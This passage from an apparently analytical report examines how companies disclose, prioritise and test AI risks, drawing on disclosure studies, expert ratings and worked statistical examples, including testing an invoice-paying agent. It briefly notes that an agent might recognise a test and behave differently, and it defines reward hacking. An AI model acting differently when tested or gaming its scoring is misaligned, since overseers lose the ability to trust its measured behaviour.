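Economic change is harder to judge because the study splits it across categories. The 25% for "devaluation of human creativity" may not show that companies worry about people's livelihoods. The category's definition includes disruption to creative and knowledge-based industries, but four of the five quoted companies are concerned with intellectual property. Disney, L'Oréal, Apple and Qualcomm mention uncertain protection for AI-generated work, infringement of other people's rights, or both. Only the Japanese trading company Itochu, when announcing a voice database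 with an actors' union, describes harm to workers, namely performers whose voices others have copied.

Saeri and colleagues quote three of the six companies that acknowledged inequality or unemployment, and all three refer directly to displacement. IBM says that AI agents could automate roles widely and displace jobs. Fortinet, a cybersecurity company, includes job displacement in a list of documented AI risks. JPMorgan's annual report states that AI and automation "may lead to workforce displacement". It is unclear from the quoted sentence whether the bank means harm to workers or a problem for its own business.

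The quotations show that companies describe economic change mainly as a threat to their business when it concerns intellectual property, but the few that mention jobs appear to recognise the loss of work as a harm. The larger problem is that 97 of the largest 100 companies did not mention job losses. None of the three quoted passages includes an estimate of how many jobs the company's own products or purchases might displace.

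### Acknowledging a risk and assessing it

The study gives companies the same credit for mentioning a risk as for testing for it and reducing it. Microsoft reported that a model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from users' voices in 27% of test prompts. Telling the model not to do this reduced the rate to 0.4%. Apple stated in its annual report that new technologies such as AI can increase the risk of accidentally disclosing personal data. The study counts each statement as one acknowledgement of privacy risk.

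Some acknowledgements do not concern the company's own AI. For example, the study counts Intel as acknowledging disinformation risk because its e-book on responsible AI mentions a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon. That mention does not show whether Intel assesses its own products for the risk.

A company may also keep its assessments private to protect commercial secrets or to avoid giving evidence to someone who might sue. Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 of the companies in June 2026 to invite corrections or suggestions of documents, but only 16 replied. The results mostly describe what companies had published by February 2026, and some have probably published more since.

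The researchers also found that 71 of the largest 100 companies said they take at least one action to reduce AI risks. This is slightly more than the 68 that acknowledged a risk, so at least three companies described a safeguard without acknowledging any AI risk. Companies rarely explained which risk a safeguard addressed. A reader who learns that a company has "human oversight" often can't tell whether the overseer is looking for biased rejections, false statements or unauthorised payments. Saeri and colleagues want disclosure rules to require companies to link each safeguard to a risk.

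### Annual filings in the United States

American listed companies must file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. Its Risk Factors section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A false or incomplete filing can lead to fines, lawsuits and criminal charges, so companies have good reason to include anything that might hurt investors. They have much less reason to include harm to other people that would not affect the share price.

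Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched for AI terms in more than 30,000 of these filings, which came from over 7,000 companies and covered 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI under Risk Factors rose from 4% to 43%. In the 2024 filings, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business.

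The researchers hand-coded 444 sentences in the 2024 filings of 50 companies to find out what those risks were. Ten were the largest American technology companies, 20 were a random sample, and 20 had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time but did not describe it as part of their business. Legal risks came up most often, including intellectual property disputes and the cost of complying with new laws. Competitive risks came next. Many companies feared they would fall behind in AI or lose customers to rivals that used it better.

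The researchers also found statements about cyberattacks, fraud, privacy, bias and unreliable systems, but none about AI displacing workers or about dangerous capabilities. This is stronger evidence than the MIT quotations are that companies see economic change as a threat to themselves, at least when they write for investors. But the sample of 50 companies is small, and it does not include JPMorgan, whose 10-K for the same year mentions workforce displacement.

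The same company can also describe its risks very differently in another document. The researchers found nothing about dangerous capabilities in the 10-Ks of Alphabet and Amazon, two of the ten technology companies. But Saeri and colleagues found that both companies acknowledged that risk in the safety frameworks they had published for their most advanced models. Someone who read only the 10-Ks could wrongly conclude that neither company had considered it.

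The filings are limited as evidence because, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found, companies of all kinds relied on general, hypothetical language. Technology companies often blamed societal risks on others, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely discussed how their own systems might contribute. The researchers did not measure how much of the text was standard wording, so this is an impression from reading the sentences.

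*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, from the business research group The Conference Board, found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, described AI as a material risk in filings available by 15 August 2025. The figure was 12% in 2023. The index excludes most of the smaller companies in the 10-K study, which probably explains much of the gap between 72% and 43%.

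Companies mentioned reputational risk most often (38%), followed by cybersecurity (20%). The Conference Board also counted 41 companies that mentioned changing regulation and 24 that mentioned intellectual property. The term "reputational risk" describes the harm to the company but gives little information about what the AI system did. A biased decision, an offensive chatbot reply and a failed software project could all damage a company's reputation, but an assessor would need a different test for each.

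These disclosures grew rapidly, probably faster than risk assessment itself. The SEC had repeatedly warned companies against exaggerating their use of AI, and shareholders had sued some companies for failing to disclose AI risks. A cautious lawyer could respond by adding a paragraph about AI risks to the next filing, even if no one at the company had assessed an AI system.

### What developers publish research on

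Developers' published research has nearly the opposite imbalance. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety or reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. If a paper came from several institutions, each received credit in proportion to its share of the authors.

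The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Universities gave far more attention to ethics and bias. Nearly all the developers in the MIT study acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but few acknowledged misalignment, so corporate documents and research papers would give readers opposite ideas of what developers work on.

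The two studies' findings differ partly because they cover different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic produce much of the influential alignment research but are not in the MIT sample. Google, Meta and Microsoft are in both studies, and of those three only Google's parent company counted as acknowledging misalignment. The type of document also matters, because a company with a large alignment team may still see no reason to mention misalignment in an annual report or a statement of AI principles.

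Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to areas where deployed AI could do serious harm, including medicine, finance, hiring, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for authorship, they found 67 such papers from companies, or 4% of the companies' research on generative AI. Nine were about medicine, eight were about misinformation, and five were in a commercial group that covered hiring, recruitment, marketing and advertising.

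The universities did only slightly better, at 6%, so most of the gap is common to the whole field, although the companies have far better data on how people use their models. The keyword search is also crude. It would miss a paper on racial bias that did not name one of the chosen settings. It also counted "reward hacking", in which a model exploits flaws in how its developers score it, as a deployment issue, though many researchers would call it an alignment problem. The study covers only work published up to March 2025, so it leaves out companies' private testing and any later research.

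The shortage of research on deployed systems matters most to companies that build on another firm's model. When a company connects its software directly to a model, it may not get all the safeguards in the developer's consumer chatbot and becomes responsible for adding its own. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many companies do this or how well their safeguards work.

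## Why harms that can be checked now dominate

Public documents show which risks companies name, but seldom why they chose them. Research inside companies points to six causes: legal liability, the tests available, losses that fall on outsiders, assessments limited to one use, short deadlines, and staff who came from privacy and legal teams. These causes reinforce one another, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

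### What 161 studies found inside companies

The broadest evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 peer-reviewed studies published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Every study involved people who work on AI in companies, and 106 used interviews. The nine reviewers were assessing their own field, since all of them have published studies of this kind and five work at Microsoft Research.

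The researchers found that several practices had become routine. In early studies, companies tested for unfair results only after a public scandal or because one employee pushed for it, if they tested at all. Some developers discovered biases by accident. From 2023 onwards, many of the people interviewed described in-house procedures, and some teams looked for bias in the training data while still defining the problem. Companies had also begun to document their models and explain their outputs in a more standard way. They had created specialist jobs and review committees, and their staff used free toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360 to calculate measures of fairness.

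Training, support and suitable tools have not kept up. More than 120 of the papers report that people responsible for this work lack the expertise to do it well, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting the column that recorded a person's sex, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant.

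More than 100 papers describe tools and guidelines as too general for the product at hand. Most tools test a model's outputs, and few help a team decide whether it has framed the problem sensibly or labelled its data fairly. Only 19 of the 161 papers propose a tool designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

The review is weaker evidence about long-range risks. Deng and colleagues illustrated the trend with fairness testing, explanation and documentation because researchers had studied those tasks most. A company could have a good routine for testing for misuse that no researcher has described. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems, and the reviewers name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies that future research should examine. The evidence of improvement over time mostly comes from comparing different people in different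 studies. However, one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also reported a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

### Legal liability

Four of the surveys in the review asked practitioners to compare their concerns. Privacy ranked first in all four, while the rank of fairness varied. The most likely reason for privacy's top rank is that privacy law arrived early and carries large fines. European practitioners often traced their awareness of responsible AI to the EU's data protection law, and practitioners in several countries said they cite legal risk when they ask managers for money.

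Hiring shows why some harms create liability more easily than others. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already covers automated screening. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law. Even when an employer doesn't intend to discriminate, the Act prohibits some practices that disadvantage one group and aren't necessary for the job, which is known as disparate impact. A rejected applicant can name the employer and the decision, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

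But liability does not guarantee a good assessment. Deng and colleagues describe studies of finance, healthcare and human resources, where discrimination and privacy laws have applied for years. Companies in those fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement, but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

Lawsuits do not always lead to published research either. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers and noted others over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. The large developers had published little research on either problem. Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies avoid publishing findings that could hurt sales or attract regulation. This is a plausible guess, inferred from the pattern of publications. If it is right, liability leads companies to assess a harm but also gives them a reason to keep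 the results private.

### What makes a harm checkable

An audit of a hiring tool comes close to being fully checkable, because it has an agreed test, a threshold and usually obtainable data.

If a hiring tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women to an interview, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the ratio between them is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. Any auditor with the same records would get the same ratio. Under federal guidelines from 1978, American agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80, the "four-fifths mark", as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have to advance 240 women to reach that mark.

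The result is reliable only if the records are accurate, the men and women applied for comparable jobs, "selected" means the same for everyone, and the groups are large enough. With 100 men and 100 women, the same rates would still give 0.70, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the tool treated both groups alike. With 1,000 in each group, it would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 audits.

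The result also depends on the convention of comparing selection rates. If the auditor compared the rejection rates of 70% and 79% instead, the ratio would be 0.89, which looks much milder. The ratio also doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, because the employer may be able to show that the tool measures what the job requires.

The agreed threshold may soon lose its official standing. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that on 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a rule withdrawing the interpretive parts of its guidelines, which probably include the advice on identifying adverse impact. A separate proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping duties, including keeping data for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC also plans to abolish the annual report in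 which larger private employers count their staff by job category, race and sex, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). The report does not cover applicants, but without it outsiders would lose one way to spot a workforce with an unusual makeup.

These changes follow a June opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch. The office concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. According to the Justice Department's summary, the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. Former agency leaders disagree, the law firm Husch Blackwell reports. They argue that decades of Supreme Court decisions support enforcing the disparate-impact provisions, and that the opinion relies heavily on a single justice's concurrence.

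Applicants can still sue under the Act itself. But if companies test for bias mainly to avoid liability, American employers are likely to test less as federal enforcement recedes. If they test as much as before, their habits, staff and existing tools probably matter more than the law. State and local requirements will make it harder to compare testing before and after the change.

Suppose a wholesaler tests an invoice-paying agent 1,000 times and sees no unauthorised payments. If the chance of failure in each run is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^1000, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. If the true failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, so the wholesaler can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of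 three.

A failure rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 failures in a million actions. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. But if the agent failed once in 10,000 actions, the wholesaler would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 test runs, and could then expect around 100 unauthorised payments in a million actions.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, that they resemble real work, and that the testers notice every failure. It also counts each test run as one action. Real fraudulent invoices can differ from those in the tests, because criminals keep changing their methods. The runs would also not resemble real work if the agent recognised a test and behaved differently.

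The wholesaler would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in a million actions. Checking each run for five minutes would take 250,000 hours, or roughly 125 years for one full-time employee. Software can do much of the checking, but then the wholesaler has to know how often the software misses a failure. Testers can find weaknesses faster by using deliberately difficult cases, but the results don't give the failure rate in ordinary use.

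The risk is partly checkable, because another team could repeat the wholesaler's test. But there is no accepted failure rate for agents that pay invoices, and no test data that reliably represent what the agent will encounter.

Companies often lack thresholds even for familiar harms. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) analysed 107 assessments and eight interviews at a large audio-streaming company. The company asked each team, on its assessment form, what difference between groups of listeners or creators should lead it to act, but teams reported that they lacked adequate measures of harm, baselines for comparison and thresholds for action. They also found the long-term effects of their systems hard to measure. These teams mostly built systems that recommend music and podcasts, so a team assessing an agent with access to a bank account will probably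 have even fewer established measures, baselines and thresholds to use.

### Costs that fall on other people

A company has less reason to look for harms that fall on other people. This can't be the whole explanation, because companies do look for discrimination, which also falls mainly on other people. But discrimination law lets applicants recover some of their losses from the employer. A worker lawfully dismissed because AI has taken over her tasks may get a redundancy payment, but she usually has no claim for years of lower earnings.

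External costs therefore matter most where the law doesn't make the company bear them. The evidence is indirect. Companies' public statements mostly describe threats to the companies themselves. Deng and colleagues report that employees often meet resistance from leadership when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, and that such work gained support once customers asked for it. A customer who buys an invoice agent may well ask whether it leaks data, but has little reason to ask whether a criminal could use the same model to write phishing emails to strangers.

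### Assessments limited to one use

Most companies assess one system or use at a time, which makes the work manageable but leaves out harms that arise from several systems together. At the streaming company, what a listener heard depended on a chain of many connected systems. Teams told Ashar and colleagues that they couldn't always anticipate harms because they did not see the whole chain. Teams further down the chain also struggled to persuade those further up to fix problems.

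This difficulty is worse between developers and deployers. Deng and colleagues cite Cobbe and colleagues (2023), who use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each company can see.

Some harms are almost invisible in a single use of AI. If 2,000 companies in a region each use AI to avoid replacing five people who leave, the region loses 10,000 job openings, but each company's form would show five vacancies and no dismissals. Near-term harms can build up in the same way. If 500 employers use a ranking tool that wrongly marks down people with career gaps, each employer sees a few questionable rejections, but an applicant with a career gap may be unable to find work anywhere.

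### Deadlines and staff

Responsible AI teams often have to work to a product team's schedule. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed said this left time for only a superficial bias check. Teams at the streaming company lacked the time and engineers to run even the tests in the company's central guidance. The problem is probably worse in small firms.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* similarly reports that, in 2024, 62% of a panel of academics and practitioners disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management enough to deal with AI. The organisers selected the panel, so the figure does not come from a survey of companies.

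A shortage of time reduces every kind of assessment, including assessments of bias, so it doesn't explain the imbalance by itself. But it does affect which tests a team can choose. In two days, a team can run a fairness toolkit, but it can't design a new test for an agent or follow a group of workers for three years.

Staff tend to look for the harms they already know. Many of those who assess AI came from privacy and legal teams, and the MIT panel described organisations adapting their privacy, data and cybersecurity functions. A privacy lawyer will know to ask where an applicant's data goes, but may not know how to find out whether an agent can approve its own payments. In interviews Deng and colleagues reviewed, many compliance staff and product managers felt unprepared to turn broad governance goals into instructions engineers could use.

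Research by large developers fits this explanation, since companies that employ many alignment researchers publish a lot about alignment. But cause and effect are hard to separate. Many companies hired privacy specialists because privacy law required the work, and when AI arrived those specialists were the obvious people to ask. Older laws therefore probably influence decisions about newer risks by shaping whom companies hired.

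### When the procedure becomes the goal

Even when a harm has a good test, a company may fail to reduce it if passing the test becomes the goal. Deng and colleagues use the term "symbolic compliance" for policies, committees and documents that satisfy a regulator without materially changing what a company does.

The idea comes largely from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to discrimination law. The law was vague about what compliance required, so employers created policies, complaint procedures and specialist offices. Courts began to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had acted diligently, even where its treatment of workers had not changed. The legal scholar Ari Waldman later described the same pattern in privacy, where companies could point to completed assessments and privacy officers while their products kept collecting data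 much as before.

The accounting scholar Michael Power described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot examine the quality of work directly, so they examine the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing more of what auditors can examine, such as written procedures and records. The audit can then go smoothly even if the work is no better.

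For example, an employer whose hiring tool has a ratio of 0.70 could lower the tool's cut-off for women until it advances 243 of them, which raises the ratio to 0.81. If managers then rejected the additional 33 women at interview, the tool would pass the four-fifths mark without the company hiring any more women, and an auditor who examined only the tool would miss this.

Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed worried that their own work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Some ran every fairness measure in a toolkit, then used the ones they picked to justify their model. The reviewers conclude only that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in AI. That caution is reasonable, because interviews can show what practitioners fear but don't measure whether users are better off.

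However, the assessments at the streaming company apparently did more than produce paperwork. They led to formal projects that improved search and recommendations, and they helped teams collect less data and add safeguards. The people who ran the assessments reported these benefits, so an independent check would be useful.

### The case for the present focus

The argument for concentrating on near-term harms starts with the people they affect. Burrows writes that automated screening can reject qualified applicants, who need work now, for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. *Nature*'s editors made a broader version of this argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. They urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday while AI already poses risks, and to discuss the actual risks seriously and act to contain them.

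Findings that can be checked also give people outside the company some power over it. An applicant's lawyer can take a ratio of 0.70 to court, and the employer's expert can recalculate it. If a company rates its risk of losing control of an AI system as "medium", nobody can show that the rating is wrong, so a regulator would find it very hard to enforce anything based on it.

Ratings that can't be checked can also be arbitrary. Suppose two assessors estimate the yearly chance that a model will help someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. One says 1 in 10,000 and the other says 1 in 10 million. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 100 expected deaths a year for the first estimate and 0.1 for the second. Both assessors could defend their estimates, and a manager who wants to launch the model can pick the lower one. The rating would look rigorous, which may be worse than having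 no rating at all. Producing it would also take time from a team that probably has too little to test for bias properly.

This case is strong enough that a deployer with little time should spend most of it testing for harms that its own system could cause now. It should not skip a discrimination test to speculate about pandemics. It should also not assign a precise score when it has no evidence for one.

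The case does not justify leaving the other risks off the register. When a company omits a risk, its managers will usually act as though the risk were zero, though they have no more evidence for zero than for "medium". The company can instead record that it has not measured the risk and list the relevant facts. The wholesaler could list the agent's payment limit, the supplier's tests and the number of clean runs, all of which a second person could verify without agreeing on a probability.

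The argument for prioritising harms that already have victims also supports assessing more harms than most companies do. Fraud and break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems both have victims now. If urgency decides what companies assess, they should assess both, even though they have fewer tests for these harms than for bias.

Enforcement depends partly on earlier work to choose a measure and a threshold. Federal agencies adopted the guidelines behind the four-fifths mark in 1978, 14 years after the Civil Rights Act. If companies assess only risks that already have a threshold, they will collect little of the data that others would need to set new ones.

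### Whether talk of catastrophe diverts attention

Some critics argue that discussing existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe, draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into premises. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then distract from the harm AI causes today. The paper responds that the release of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the concern, and that more investment would not necessarily distract anyone. It accepts that technology executives could distract from current harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead.

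Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the experiments between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split equally between the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants in the treatment groups each read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

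The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study, but the evidence for this increase was weaker in the third.

One result did suggest distraction, as the existential headlines in the second study lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The third study, which had more participants, found no such effect. Overall, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever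 headlines they read.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about catastrophe makes individuals care less about bias. But they measured reactions to a few headlines, and participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a compliance team has to divide limited working hours between them. Hoes drew a limited conclusion in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

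*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. That could happen even if the public remained just as worried about bias.

Large developers' published research has shifted away from bias and towards alignment, as the critics would expect. But alignment research also helps companies sell models that follow instructions, and Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to commercial incentives. They did not test whether talk of existential risk contributed.

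Most other companies have the opposite imbalance, since they rarely mention long-range risks. They would have to do much more work on those risks before it took much time from their work on bias or privacy. The danger of this is greatest in a company with a very small team. If one employee has ten hours to assess an applicant-ranking tool and spends six on remote catastrophes, the discrimination test will be less thorough. If the employee instead spent one hour confirming that the supplier has tested for dangerous capabilities, nine would remain for checking harms to applicants.

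## Deciding which risks to include

An assessor with ten hours has to leave most risks out, and many do so without noticing, because they assess whatever the company's questionnaire happens to ask about. A company can choose more deliberately in five steps:

1. Start from a complete list of AI risks that someone outside the company has compiled.
2. Screen each risk by the company's role, its sector and how far its systems reach.
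3. Decide whose losses count.
4. Rate the risks that remain.
5. Record the reason for each exclusion and what would reverse it.

For example, a hypothetical bank has 2 million customers and 600 customer service staff. It buys an AI agent that answers customers in a chat window, reads their account records, and refunds fees and disputed card payments of up to $200 without staff approval. A software vendor built the agent on a frontier developer's general-purpose model. The bank is therefore a deployer, and it has no direct contact with the people who trained the model.

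### Starting from a complete list

The AI Risk Repository, the MIT catalogue behind the study of 200 companies, is a good place to start. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,725 risks from earlier lists. The catalogue's 24 categories fall under seven headings: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, people's interaction with AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems.

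A company that relies on a single older list will probably miss the risks that list omits. For example, only 7% of the earlier lists covered risks from several AI agents interacting, which the bank could face if customers start using their own agents to claim refunds. Older lists also use the same word for different problems. "Privacy" can mean that a model leaks personal data or that a government watches its citizens, so a company could mark privacy as covered after checking for only one of them.

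The catalogue also classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they arise before or after release. The bank can use these categories to help identify risks. For example, a wrongful refund might result from a criminal's lie or the agent's mistake, and the bank would need different safeguards for each.

This list contains only what earlier writers thought of, so the bank should add problems from its own complaints and incidents. About an eighth of the 1,725 entries were too vague to categorise or were not really risks.

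### How 272 experts rated the list

The catalogue does not rank risks by severity. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries which risks are worst. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

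For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" meant up to 1 million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or a comparable harm that has no price, such as the global collapse of democracy.

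The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity in the first scenario.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
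| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The order of the five means very little, because their average severities differ by at most 0.05 points. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states racing to release AI and neglecting safety.

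Without new safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%. Three of these are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). The experts therefore consider economic disruption one of the most likely catastrophes even after a reasonable effort to prevent it, but very few large companies mention it.

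The ranking also depends on the question experts are asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most.

### Why the percentages are beliefs

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is the average of experts' estimates. Nobody can measure the frequency of an AI catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 the way an insurer can count how many of 10,000 houses burned down last year, because there is only one such period and it has not finished. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief and use 10% only as a reference point for comparing risks.

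An average can also hide disagreement. If 80 experts out of 100 say 5% and the other 20 say 75%, the average is 19%, an estimate that none of them gave. This matters here because the panel disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The intervals in the table show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth.

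The researchers' recruitment method probably raised the figures. They invited 826 experts through the two channels they could track, and 163 took part. Others came through targeted outreach or volunteered on a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are likely to be more worried than those who ignore it, and each expert rated the risks they had specialised in. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do.

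Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They reply that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but estimates of 20% and 2% would also meet that standard. Earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. These aren't directly comparable, since one tournament counted only events that kill at least 800 million people.

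The "catastrophic" level is also very wide, running from $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, to more than $10 trillion. The researchers first set the minimum at $10 billion but raised it because some AI risks already do more damage than that each year. Worldwide losses of $20 billion a year would still reach $100 billion if an expert added them up over five years. One expert might therefore put points in this category for many scattered losses from false information, and another for a pandemic. The scale also has a gap, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

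Nobody can combine the 18 risks into a single figure either, because they overlap. For example, a model with dangerous capabilities also makes attacks with weapons more likely. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but Saeri and colleagues explicitly warn against this reading.

The bank shouldn't copy these percentages into its risk register, because they describe harm to the world from all AI systems combined. It can use the study to check the register for omissions. If hundreds of specialists consider a risk severe, the bank should have a specific reason for leaving it out.

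### Screening by role, sector and reach

The experts also rated who is responsible for dealing with each risk. They gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated deployers as moderately to highly responsible for many risks. They considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable but assigned them little responsibility. The responsibility ratings combine the ability to act, the duty to act and how much someone causes the harm, so a high rating doesn't show which of the three the experts had in mind.

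The bank therefore can't exclude a risk merely because the developer has more responsibility for it. It can sort risks into those it will assess itself, those for which it will check another company's assessment, and those it will leave out. Help with biological weapons belongs in the second group.

Partnership on AI's draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) encourages companies to identify which risks they can reduce themselves, which need action by vendors, customers or governments, and what leverage they have over those parties. Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Due diligence guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, covers a company's business relationships as well as its own operations.

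A company's sector suggests which risks to consider first. The Delphi panel considered finance highly vulnerable to fraud, security flaws in AI systems and AI failures. It considered health care highly vulnerable to privacy loss, discrimination and overreliance, and gave hotels and restaurants lower ratings for most risks. A company should use such ratings to add risks to its assessment, but be cautious about using them to remove any. For example, a hotel chain whose AI agent handles bookings and payments could face much the same fraud as a bank.

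Reach covers what a system can do and how many people it affects. The bank's agent can read 2 million customers' records and move money, so it needs far more scrutiny than a tool that summarises meetings. The agent can also affect people who never use it, including the 600 staff whose work it may take over.

### Whose losses count

Suppose the bank's assessors compare two risks. They estimate a 20% chance each year that the agent discriminates against a group of customers, which would cost $5 million, all paid by the bank. They also estimate a 0.1% chance each year that attackers use the agent to break into the bank's systems and then disrupt payments at many other banks. That would cost society $10 billion, but the bank would pay only $50 million of it.

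| Risk | Chance per year | Loss to society | Expected loss to society | Loss to the bank | Expected loss to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20% | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Serious misuse | 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $50,000 |

Misuse is ten times as large a risk as discrimination if the assessors count everyone's losses, but only a twentieth as large if they count just the bank's. The bank would have to pay $1 billion after an attack, a tenth of the total damage, for the two risks to be equally large for the bank.

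The bank needs both figures. It uses its own expected loss to decide how much insurance to buy, but a regulator or a customer can learn almost nothing from that figure about the danger to them. The bank can keep two columns in its register and include a risk if the figure in either column is large. Partnership on AI makes the same distinction with two terms from corporate reporting. "Financial materiality" concerns investors and lenders, and "impact materiality" concerns effects on people, society and the environment.

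Partnership on AI also suggests ranking effects on people by how many they reach, how serious they are and whether they can be remedied. Expected losses don't reflect the last criterion. The bank can pay a wrongly refused refund a week later, but it can't take back a customer's personal details once a criminal has them.

The 0.1% should cover only the risk the agent adds. If attackers could get into the same systems just as easily by tricking an employee, removing the agent would prevent very little of the $10 billion loss. An assessor who ignores this will overstate the risk of every system the bank owns.

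### Where risk grids fail

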